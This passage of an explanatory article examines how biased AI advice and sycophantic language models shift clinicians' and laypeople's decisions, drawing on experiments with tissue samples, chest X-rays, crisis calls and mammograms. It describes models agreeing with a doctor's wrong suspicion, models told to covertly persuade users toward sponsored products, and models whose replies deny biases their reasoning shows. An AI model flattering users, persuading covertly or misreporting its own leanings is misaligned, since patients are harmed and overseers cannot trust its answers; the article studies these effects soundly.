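# How sycophancy and deference let biased AI systems shift human judgement in medical and other high-stakes decisions

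## Biased advice, sycophancy and deference: what the terms mean

AI decision support is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use it to read scans and tissue slides, and courts and employers use comparable tools. This arrangement depends on the person to catch the software's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with a simple task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. A person looks at a simulated tissue sample of 2,500 cells, some dark and some light, and must call it positive for an invented disease if most of the cells are dark. In this sample 60% are light, so the right answer is negative. But the AI system has labelled the sample "POSITIVE" above the image, so the person has to choose between following the label and judging by the cells.

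The system in that experiment gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples. Its ten mistakes were on the ten samples with 40% dark cells. A system with the same accuracy but random errors would get one or two in every ten samples of each kind wrong. An error that goes in the same direction on an identifiable kind of case is a systematic error, or bias. Random errors partly cancel out over many patients, but a systematic error affects the same kind of patient each time, and the overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal it.

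The tissue system has a constant bias: it shows the same wrong label to every user. Sycophancy, by contrast, depends on the user. It is the tendency of a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which responds to text with text) to move its answer towards the user's stated or implied view further than the evidence warrants. Suppose two doctors describe the same breathless patient to an AI system, and one mentions that she suspects pneumonia while the other mentions that she suspects a clot in the lung. A system with a constant bias against diagnosing clots will steer both doctors away from that diagnosis, whereas a sycophantic system will tend to favour whichever diagnosis each doctor already suspects.

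A model should revise its answer when a doctor adds a new blood result, so not every change of answer is sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat sycophancy as a failure in this generally useful process that occurs when the model gives the user's bare assertion too much weight. They judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, because an unsupported guess can happen to be true and good evidence can point to the wrong answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines sycophancy more loosely as alignment with the user's beliefs, which often makes the answer less truthful. This definition makes it hard to tell a sycophantic model from one that agrees with a doctor who has good grounds. *BASIL* (2025) offers a statistical way to separate the two, by comparing the model's shift with the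 one prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence.

Constant bias often starts in skewed training data. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a screening tool trained on records from a dengue outbreak. Outside an outbreak, it may overdiagnose dengue and neglect influenza and the common cold. The people who build or run a system can also introduce bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the audit of a commercial algorithm for choosing patients who need extra care. The algorithm used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and it passed over many Black patients because less money is spent on them than on others who are equally ill. An operator could also add bias on purpose, for example by instructing a language model to favour one manufacturer's drug, and a clinician could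 not easily tell this from unintended bias in the data. Sycophancy, by contrast, comes mainly from training on user approval. Shapira and colleagues note that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm them, so this training rewards agreement.

### Deference and its forms

Deference means adopting another's judgement in place of one's own. A person can defer to an AI system, as when a junior doctor writes down the software's diagnosis without forming a view, and a model can defer to a person, as when it drops a correct diagnosis because the doctor objects. Deference is not a mistake in itself, since a patient benefits when a tired doctor defers to a system that happens to be right.

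Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted false electrocardiogram readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients then received drugs they did not need. In an error of omission, the person misses something the machine did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. Omission errors were, if anything, more frequent than commission errors in that experiment, but the difference was statistically significant in only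 one of three conditions.

Anchoring is a matter of degree. It means staying too close to a value or answer seen first, even when adjusting away from it. Take a pathologist who would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 30%, sees the software's figure of 60%, and writes 45%. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, who studied this task with 28 pathology experts, describe a common measure of the pull, the weight of advice:

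weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. The pathologist's weight is (45 − 30) / (60 − 30), or 0.5. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so this weight is not in itself evidence of a bias. The problem arises when a person gives bad advice the same weight as good advice.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the misuse and disuse of automation. A radiologist over-relies if she calls a healthy woman back for tests only because the software marked the scan. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies by rejecting an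 accurate AI diagnosis. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), people have to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A general attitude of trust or suspicion is therefore not enough to avoid both errors.

Researchers use these words differently. Von Felten and colleagues, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, count a case as over-reliance only if the person was right before the advice and then switched to a wrong answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases in which a person was wrong and took correct advice. A safer approach is to record for each case whether the person's unaided answer, the advice and the final decision were right. Of the eight possible combinations, five matter most here.

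| Person alone | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance, in the narrow sense |
| right | wrong | right | justified self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | justified reliance on the advice |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | false confirmation |

False confirmation occurs when a wrong AI output supports a person's wrong judgement, which makes the judgement harder to revise. It is also the hardest case to study because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, when the person and the advice agree from the outset, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the advice or independently held the same opinion.

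### Sorting, sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Many medical decisions sort cases into classes that determine what happens next, such as positive or negative, or urgent or routine. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative. A constant tendency to call cases positive lowers specificity and sends healthy people for further tests, while a tendency to call them negative lowers sensitivity and sends sick people home. Sánchez reports that outside researchers checked an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the episodes, and its specificity was 83%.

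The chance that a positive label is correct also depends on prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the disease. Von Felten and colleagues give the standard example of breast screening with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and the test marks 80 of them. It also marks 990 of the 9,900 women without cancer, so only 80 of the 1,070 positive results, about 7%, are true. Physicians, too, often mistake the sensitivity for this figure. A reader who makes that mistake will treat a positive label as 80% certain and see little reason to look again.

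### The follow rate

How much damage does wrong advice do? The answer needs two quantities. The first is u, the share of cases that the person would get wrong alone. The second is the follow rate f: among the cases that the person would have got right alone, the share in which wrong advice makes them err. Of all the cases with wrong advice, a share u goes wrong anyway. The remaining share, 1 − u, would have gone right, and a fraction f of it now goes wrong too. The error rate on cases where the advice is wrong is therefore

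u + (1 − u)f

In an invented example, a pathologist reads 100 slides that the software has mislabelled. She would misread 20% of them on her own, and her follow rate is 50%. She therefore misreads 20 slides in any case and follows the wrong label on 40 of the other 80. That makes 60 errors, three times as many as without the software. If her follow rate were 0%, she would make only the original 20 errors, and if it were 100%, she would misread every slide.

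The formula assumes that wrong advice never leads someone who was mistaken to the right answer. Campagner and colleagues include that pattern in their list, but in a yes-or-no decision it requires a person to go against both her own first judgement and the machine's. The formula can also be solved for f. If one group reads cases with wrong advice and errs at rate e, and a comparable group reads the same cases alone and errs at rate u, then f = (e − u) / (1 − u).

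Published percentages are often not follow rates. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, but they divide the number of overturned correct judgements by all assessments, including those in which the advice was good or the expert was wrong to begin with. The follow rate will be higher because its denominator is smaller.

The share of final diagnoses that match a wrong AI label can differ widely from the follow rate, which is the share of initially correct diagnoses that change to match it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without an AI system's label, four weeks apart. The label was wrong in 120 readings, and the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). Only 12 of those 93 had changed from right to wrong. In the other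 81, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the system, so Guo and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that the pathologists "adopted" the wrong label in all 93. At most 39 of the 120 readings can have been right unaided, so the follow rate is at least 12 in 39, or 31%.

Across the whole trial, the pathologists erred in 16.8% of their unaided readings, but on the cases that the system got wrong, they erred in at least 67.5% of them. The value of u therefore has to come from the cases on which the advice was wrong. Anyone who puts the general error rate into the formula instead will blame the advice for mistakes that the difficulty of the cases explains.

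### When a human check protects

Hospitals have a person check an AI system's output in the hope that the two will rarely be wrong on the same case. This hope is reasonable if their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to err on a case when the system does. Suppose a system errs on 10 of 100 cases and the pathologist from the example above checks them all. If she errs on 20% of cases regardless of what the system does, she misses 2 of its 10 mistakes. If her follow rate is 50%, she misses 6, so she catches 4 mistakes instead of 8 even though her skill hasn't changed.

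Campagner and colleagues state the condition formally as statistical independence between the human's judgement and the machine's, given the true state of the patient. They equate this with a setting, which they call idealised, in which neither sees the other's output beforehand. Keeping the two apart is necessary, but the lung trial suggests that it is not enough. Some cases are hard for everyone, and if people working unaided err on 67.5% of the cases the machine gets wrong, they will miss nearly 7 of the 10 machine errors without any copying. The overlap need not be so large. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that physicians and language models make different kinds of errors, and that when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians still named it 30% to 38% of the time. A human check depends on such differences, and contact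 between the human and the machine can destroy them in two ways.

A person may copy the model, which the follow rate measures. People also copied each other before AI. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and at some centres the second can see what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second did the same in 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and in 69.8% if it was hidden. Such agreement has a drawback, because a disagreement would have sent the case to arbitration. The comparison is observational, and the centres may have differed in other respects. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* also found that the readings were not fully independent,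 with more agreement when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. It found no adverse effect on the service's results.

The other is that the model copies the person. A doctor types in her suspected diagnosis, which is wrong, and asks for an opinion. The model agrees with her, though it would have named the right disease if she had not mentioned her suspicion. The patient's record now shows two matching judgements, but only one of them is based on the evidence. The follow rate does not count this failure, because the doctor was already wrong before the advice and did not change her mind, but she has lost the correction she would otherwise have received. The hospital will also miss the failure if it tests the model on case descriptions that contain no doctor's opinion, because the model then has nothing to copy.

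## What a constant error in the advice does to human decisions

Of these two failures, the person's copying is easier to study, because a researcher can choose the advice beforehand and show everyone the same wrong label. Vicente and Matute did this in three experiments with an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. The first tested whether people follow a label that contradicts what they can see. The second also tested whether people keep making the system's mistakes once it is gone, and the third tested whether working alone first protects them.

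### Three experiments with an invented disease

Dark cells made up 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% of each tissue sample. Half of the participants learned that a mostly dark sample was positive and the other half learned the reverse, so a preference for one colour could not explain the results. This account follows the first version. Everyone practised until they could classify at least five of six samples correctly. In the test, one group saw only the samples. The other also saw the labels, which the instructions described as the output of an AI system. No such system existed, and Vicente and Matute had fixed the labels in advance. The label was always wrong on samples with 40% dark cells. In the first experiment, they left these samples out of the first ten so that participants began with a run of correct labels.

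The 169 participants in that experiment were psychology students with an average age of 18. Those who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.69 for those who worked alone. Students who made more of these errors also rated the system as more helpful and more accurate. Trust may have led them to follow the system, but it is just as plausible that they rated it highly because they had accepted its wrong labels and so had no reason to doubt them.

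For the second experiment, Vicente and Matute recruited 199 volunteers through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. With the labels, the volunteers erred on 35% of the critical samples, and without them on 6%. Both groups saw the same samples in the same order, and chance decided who was in which group, so the formula for the follow rate applies directly:

f = (0.35 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.31

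The wrong label therefore caused errors on about 30% of the critical samples that people would have classified correctly alone. The same calculation gives about 16% for the students. The volunteers also made more errors on the last five critical samples than on the first five. By then they had seen more wrong labels but also far more correct ones, and Vicente and Matute suggest that growing trust, habit or fatigue made them check less.

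The average error rate was 35%, but the spread of the results suggests that some volunteers followed nearly every wrong label and others hardly any. The standard deviation between volunteers was 39 percentage points, whereas it would have been about 15 if each volunteer had had the same 35% chance of error on each of the ten samples. The follow rate of 0.31 is therefore a poor prediction for any one person, and a hospital that tests a handful of its doctors could get a figure far from the average for all of them.

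After the 60 labelled samples, the volunteers classified 25 more without labels. Those who had worked with the system still misclassified 18% of the critical samples, compared with 5% in the other group. Five of the new samples had exactly as many dark cells as light ones, so no answer was correct. On average, the volunteers who had worked with the system put 2.91 of these five into the class that it had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.15 in the other group.

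In the third experiment, 197 new volunteers did the task on 40 samples with the labels and 40 without. About half had the labels first, and the others worked alone first. The error rates on the critical samples show that people who first worked alone did not resist the wrong labels, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to know the task well enough to do so.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
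|---|---|---|
| Second: labels, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: labels, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then labels | 7% | 37% |

People who worked alone first erred on 37% of the critical samples once the labels appeared, the same rate as people who had the labels from the start. When the labels were removed, the second group's error rate fell only to 33%, which was not a statistically significant change. On the evenly mixed samples, this group chose the system's favoured class an average of 3.72 times out of five, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet seen any labels.

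Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for these lasting errors. People who have relied on labels may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. The second explanation fits better. A simple rule, that a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark, reproduces every label the system gave. Anyone who learned this rule in place of the one in the instructions would misclassify the critical samples and also call the evenly mixed ones positive. Slow recovery of attention would not explain why the answers to the mixed samples leaned in one direction. The reason the errors halved in the second experiment but hardly fell in the third is less clear. The false rule may have been easier to learn in the third, where a quarter of all labels were wrong, compared with a sixth in the second.

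When asked afterwards, 58% of the volunteers who had seen labels in the second experiment said they had detected mistakes in them, as did 80.7% of all participants in the third. But being suspicious of a system in general helps little if people can't tell which of its labels to reject.

The participants in these experiments were students and online volunteers, and nobody's health depended on their answers. The unaided phase followed directly after the aided one, so the results don't show whether the errors would last a week. The task was also very easy. In the second experiment, people working alone classified almost 99% of the first 60 samples correctly, whereas the labels were right on 83%. No hospital would buy a system so much worse than its staff. Real systems are often as good as the people they advise or better, which makes it more reasonable to follow them and harder to notice when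 they fail. Vicente and Matute also chose a task in which expertise could not help, so their results don't show whether a trained clinician would have resisted the errors.

### Clinicians with systematically biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden loss of adequate lung function, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians assessed two patients without AI predictions and six with them. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for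 the other three, from a deliberately biased one.

The biases resembled those a model might learn from poor data. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes another that overstated heart failure in patients with obesity. The models scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. When a score was 50 or more, half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas of the X-ray on which the model had based its prediction.

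Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their diagnoses. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps, to 61.7%, and by 9.1 points with them, to 63.9%. For the biased models without heatmaps, a rough follow rate is (0.383 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 0.15. This assumes that every biased prediction was wrong and that the clinicians would have erred on 27% of these patients unaided. If some of the predictions were correct, the follow rate on the wrong ones was probably higher.

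The heatmaps should have revealed the models' bias. The University of Michigan reports that they highlighted features irrelevant to what was wrong with the lungs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour's explanation for why clinicians could miss this is that they have to understand both what a heatmap is supposed to convey and what the one in front of them shows. The heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out that they help. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

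The average effect of such a model on patients depends on how many of them its bias affects. Suppose that a model without heatmaps raises accuracy by 2.9 points for most patients, as the accurate model did, and lowers it by 11.3 points for the rest, as the biased models did. The gains and losses cancel out if the bias affects a share p of patients such that 2.9(1 − p) = 11.3p, or about 20%. If one in ten of a hospital's patients were over 80, a model biased against that age group would therefore raise the hospital's overall accuracy, even though accuracy for those patients would fall by 11 points.

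The clinicians in the study may have been easier to mislead than they would be in practice, because they had no patient in front of them and no colleague to ask. Two thirds of them also did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report for radiology professionals. However, in an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect the time pressure of ordinary clinical work to make such errors worse.

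### Who gets the police: the wording of biased advice

A model can also introduce unequal treatment where there was none. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight call summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Because the emergencies were otherwise the same, any consistent difference in participants' decisions had to come from the man's described identity.

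One group decided without advice. The others got advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police when the case involved an African-American or Muslim man. Some of these participants got a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). The rest got only a description, which was either a flag on the call for risk of violence or no flag.

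Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio of 1 means two groups receive the same treatment. Without advice, clinicians showed no significant difference by race (0.84) or religion (0.85). With biased recommendations, the ratio was 1.54 for African-American men compared with white men, and 1.49 for Muslim men compared with those whose religion the summary did not mention. At a ratio of 1.54, a clinician who would call the police for 20% of white callers would do so for about 28% of otherwise identical African-American callers. The participants without medical expertise reacted similarly, with ratios of 1.55 for race and 1.72 for religion.

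When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, neither group showed a significant difference by race or religion. Adam and colleagues conclude that a flag lets people keep their own unbiased judgement, but the evidence for this is stronger for religion than for race. Among clinicians, the ratio for African-American men with flags was 1.12 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.65). That range includes both 1, which would mean no bias, and the 1.54 found with recommendations.

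Flags also weakened the unbiased model's influence, so a hospital that uses them gives up some of the benefit of good advice. The unbiased model's recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.74, but its flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Among participants without medical expertise, the flag had no significant effect. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags and ignored the biased model's. This may not reflect good judgement, because the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues note that clinicians may simply have found this excessive.

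The study has no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it measures unequal treatment, not accuracy. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that stating a man's race or religion openly may have put participants on their guard, and that a name, an accent or a photograph might have revealed biases that the group without advice did not show. If so, the model would have added to an existing bias rather than created one. In either case, the clinicians did not keep the model's bias out of their decisions, although those who worked without advice showed no bias.

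### Leanings that the user cannot see

Adam and colleagues biased their model by training GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on just 2,000 additional short sentences. Participants could have discovered the pattern only by comparing many calls, but each saw only eight. A modern language model is even harder to check because it can give a fluent justification for a biased answer.

*Value Leakage* (2026) examines unintended biases of this kind. In one task, a model has to pick an activity, and the test is whether it picks the one it prefers more often than it should. The replies shown to users were more likely to deny any bias than the reasoning the models wrote before answering, and the paper concludes that people who read only the replies would probably be significantly misled. A doctor who suspects a bias therefore can't settle the matter by asking the model. The study did not test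 whether people act on the models' answers.

To measure how a constant error in advice changes decisions, researchers have to give a model a known bias and record what people choose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) does this with a choice of books, some of them sponsored. It compares an ordinary search page that ranks sponsored books higher, a chat that only lists them first, and a chat in which a language model is told to persuade people to select them. In one further version, the sponsored books are labelled and people receive a warning, and in another, the model is told to hide its intention. The experiment records which book people choose, whether they would rather keep it than take a dollar, and whether they can tell which books the model was promoting. People then learn about the sponsorship and choose again.

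The same design would suit the earlier example of a model instructed to favour one manufacturer's drug. Researchers would need to measure how much the model influences a doctor's choice separately from whether she notices the bias, because she can discount it only if she notices it. Telling her about the bias and asking her to choose again would also show how much of the influence remains once she knows. A prescription is a harder case than a book in one respect, because a bad choice can harm the patient, who never saw the conversation.

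### How small biases grow with repetition

Vicente and Matute's participants learned a bias from a system designed to be wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a human bias into a machine and back to people. Fifty people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "sad" for 53% of all the groups.

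Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 judgements to train an image-recognition network. When they tested it on 300 new groups of faces, again half of them sad, it classified 65% as sad. The network had increased the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. The bias grew because the human judgements were right only 63% of the time. When the faces are a poor guide to people's answers, a network can improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. Two further tests supported this explanation. A network trained on accurate answers with a 3-point bias reproduced that bias, and one trained on random answers with the same bias classified every group as sad.

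Glickman and Sharot then had a new set of 50 people do the task with the biased network. On each trial, people gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed, they changed their own about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer on that trial, also shifted. They answered "sad" for 49.9% of the groups before working with the network and for 61.4% in the last of six rounds with it. They could not have copied these answers, so they must have learned the bias from earlier trials.

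Participants' bias did not grow in this way when they saw other people's answers. They answered "sad" 51.5% of the time, up from 50.6% beforehand. The human answers were less biased than the network's, and participants were less willing to change their minds for another person. To separate these two causes, Glickman and Sharot told one group that the network's answers came from humans, and another group that human answers came from the network. Both groups then answered "sad" about 55% of the time, an increase, but a smaller one than when participants saw the network's answers and knew their source. Both the content of the advice and the belief that it came from a machine therefore contributed.

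Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which small errors keep growing. They demonstrated one turn of it, from people to a network and on to other people. They did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so further growth is an extrapolation. It is plausible in medicine, because new models often learn from doctors' diagnoses, and more and more of those doctors will have had advice from an earlier model. But a hospital can break the loop by training the next model on outcomes that do not depend on the doctors' opinion, such as the result of a later biopsy.

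The effect also appears in judgements that have no right answer. Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to produce pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. A hundred people picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs of men and women of different races, before and after they saw some of these pictures for a second and a half each. Seeing the pictures, which offered no advice on the question, raised their choice of white men from 32% to 38%. There was no rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead.

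### Why a systematic error does more damage than random ones

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot compared a biased algorithm with an equally inaccurate one that made random errors, a comparison missing from the experiments with the tissue samples, the X-rays and the crisis calls. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage that moved to the right. They then worked with three algorithms: one that was always accurate, one that overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and one that made random errors in both directions. The errors of the biased and random algorithms were the same size on average.

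Only the biased algorithm shifted people's judgement. Working alone, the 120 participants overestimated the percentage by an average of 0.6 points. This rose to 2.7 points with the biased algorithm and 1.2 points with the random algorithm, but only the first increase was statistically significant. The shift was larger in a follow-up in which 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm. They overestimated by an average of 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and the overestimate grew by about a point with each of the five rounds. As in the experiment with the faces, people gave these estimates before they saw the algorithm's answer.

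Two other results help explain why such a shift could escape notice. The average size of the 120 participants' errors hardly changed, from 15.0 points before to 14.7 with the biased algorithm, so someone who monitored only their overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Participants also believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

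The difference between the two kinds of error also follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that an estimate has a constant bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. If someone averages n such estimates with independent random errors, the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. The random algorithm in the dot experiment had a standard deviation of 30 points, so the average of 25 of its estimates would typically be off by about 6 points. The average of 25 estimates from the biased algorithm would still be off by 25 points. The same principle applies to a patient who has only a few scans. If a system misses her tumour this year because of a random error, it will probably find the tumour next year, but a system that always misses that kind of tumour will miss it again.

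A systematic error also concentrates the harm on particular patients. Suppose there are six equally common classes of tissue sample, people working alone misjudge 6% of the samples in each class, and the follow rate is 0.31, as in the second experiment. A system that is wrong at random on a sixth of all samples would raise the error rate in every class from 6% to about 11%. A system that is wrong on one entire class would raise the error rate in that class to 35% and leave the other five at 6%. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, one group of patients bears all of the added harm. This calculation assumes that people follow both kinds of mistake equally often. They might follow random mistakes less often, because some would occur on samples so clear that everybody would notice the error.

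Such concentrations occur in medical software. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes Glocker and colleagues' analysis of how well models read a large public collection of chest X-rays. Compared with the average across groups, the models were 7% to 8% worse for women at recognising an X-ray with no abnormality, and 11% to 12% worse for Black patients at recognising fluid around the lungs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model with certified radiologists on 666 cases. The model matched or exceeded the radiologists overall on three findings, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups of patients than theirs did. A hospital that chose by overall performance could pick the model and increase the differences between groups.

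Doctors make systematic errors too. One radiologist may be too quick to dismiss shadows near the heart and another too slow. Because their habits differ, the second may catch a mistake the first makes about a patient. A shared tool makes this less likely, because it gives every reader who uses it the same wrong answer on the same patient. The second tissue experiment shows how much this matters when two people read each sample and the hospital relies on at least one of them being right.

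| Readers who see the wrong label | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% |
| one | 0.06 × 0.35 = 2% |
| both | 0.35 × 0.35 = 12% |

The table assumes that the readers influence each other only through the label. In reality, some cases are hard for everyone, as in the lung trial, so two unaided readers are less safe than the table shows. The order of the rows would still be the same.

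Adding more readers can make decisions worse. The pathologist in the earlier example errs on 60% of the slides that the software has mislabelled, but would err on 20% of them without the label. If three such pathologists see the same wrong label and vote, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, compared with about 10% without the label. Voting improves decisions only if each voter is right more often than not, and a shared error can make every reader in a department wrong more often than right about one kind of patient.

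The same holds between hospitals, since a mistaken algorithm affects the patients of everyone who has bought it, while a mistaken doctor affects only her own. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that operators applied the spending-based algorithm described earlier to about 200 million Americans. It selected 17.7% of Black patients for extra help, but would have selected 46.5% if it had used a measure of illness instead of spending. A patient could not have corrected this by getting a second opinion at another hospital with the same algorithm, because the same error would have occurred there.

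There is one respect in which a systematic error is preferable. Because it is predictable, someone who finds it can correct it for all patients at once. The designers of the tissue system would only have to change its threshold, and a hospital that knew of the weakness could send all samples with around 40% dark cells to a pathologist who doesn't see the label. Nothing comparable is possible with random mistakes. (Whether it is enough to warn the readers and leave the correction to them is a separate question, which experiments in 2026 have tested.)

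The advantage depends on finding the error, which is harder when people have worked with the biased system. A hospital might compare the system's labels with the final diagnoses in its records, sorted by type of patient. If the doctors saw the labels before making those diagnoses, some of the system's mistakes will be recorded as correct diagnoses. Switching the system off for a month and comparing its labels with the doctors' unaided diagnoses may not help either, if the doctors have learned its errors as the volunteers did. A sound comparison needs a reference that the system has not influenced, such as a laboratory test, the later course of the disease, or the judgement of doctors who have never used it.

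## Why people follow wrong advice, and when they do not

The volunteers who classified tissue samples followed wrong labels on about 31% of the samples they would have judged correctly alone. For the clinicians in Jabbour's study, the figure was roughly 15%. So people usually kept to their own answer. A common explanation for why they sometimes give it up is that seeing the advice changes how they work. A radiologist who sees the software's assessment next to a mammogram, for example, would look at the image less carefully because part of the work seems done, and her own estimate would start from the software's. If something looked odd, she would have to decide whether a closer look was worth the time. She would also feel less responsible for the result because the software had assessed the image too. Some parts of this explanation have much better evidence than others, and the evidence comes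 from separate experiments with different people and tasks.

### A wrong category on the screen

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, examined whether experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly benign findings to probable cancer. A suggested category accompanied each mammogram. The radiologists believed that it came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the readers a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez reports how often the readers chose the right category:

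| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Highest possible follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

Dratsch and colleagues had nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication for radiologists, points out. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% may therefore not all be harm done by the wrong suggestions. The right suggestions may have helped, in which case the readers would have scored below 79.7% alone. The last column of the table is therefore an upper limit. It assumes that the readers would have done as well alone as with right suggestions, and that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard. If readers working alone would have been right on only half of the mammograms, the follow rate would be 60% for the inexperienced readers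 and 9% for the very experienced.

The conditions of the experiment could have pushed the result either way. A careless reader could not harm a patient, which probably made it easier to accept a suggestion. But almost a third of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and this may have made some readers suspicious. Other studies, including Jabbour's, do measure accuracy without AI for comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes another, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong recommendations also pushed accuracy below its level without AI.

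Wrong advice does not always mislead people more when they think it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Glickman and Sharot, by contrast, found that people were less willing to change their minds in response to another person than to a network. The two results are compatible if people follow whoever they think is competent, because the other people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment were ordinary participants, not experts.

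### Less attention to the case

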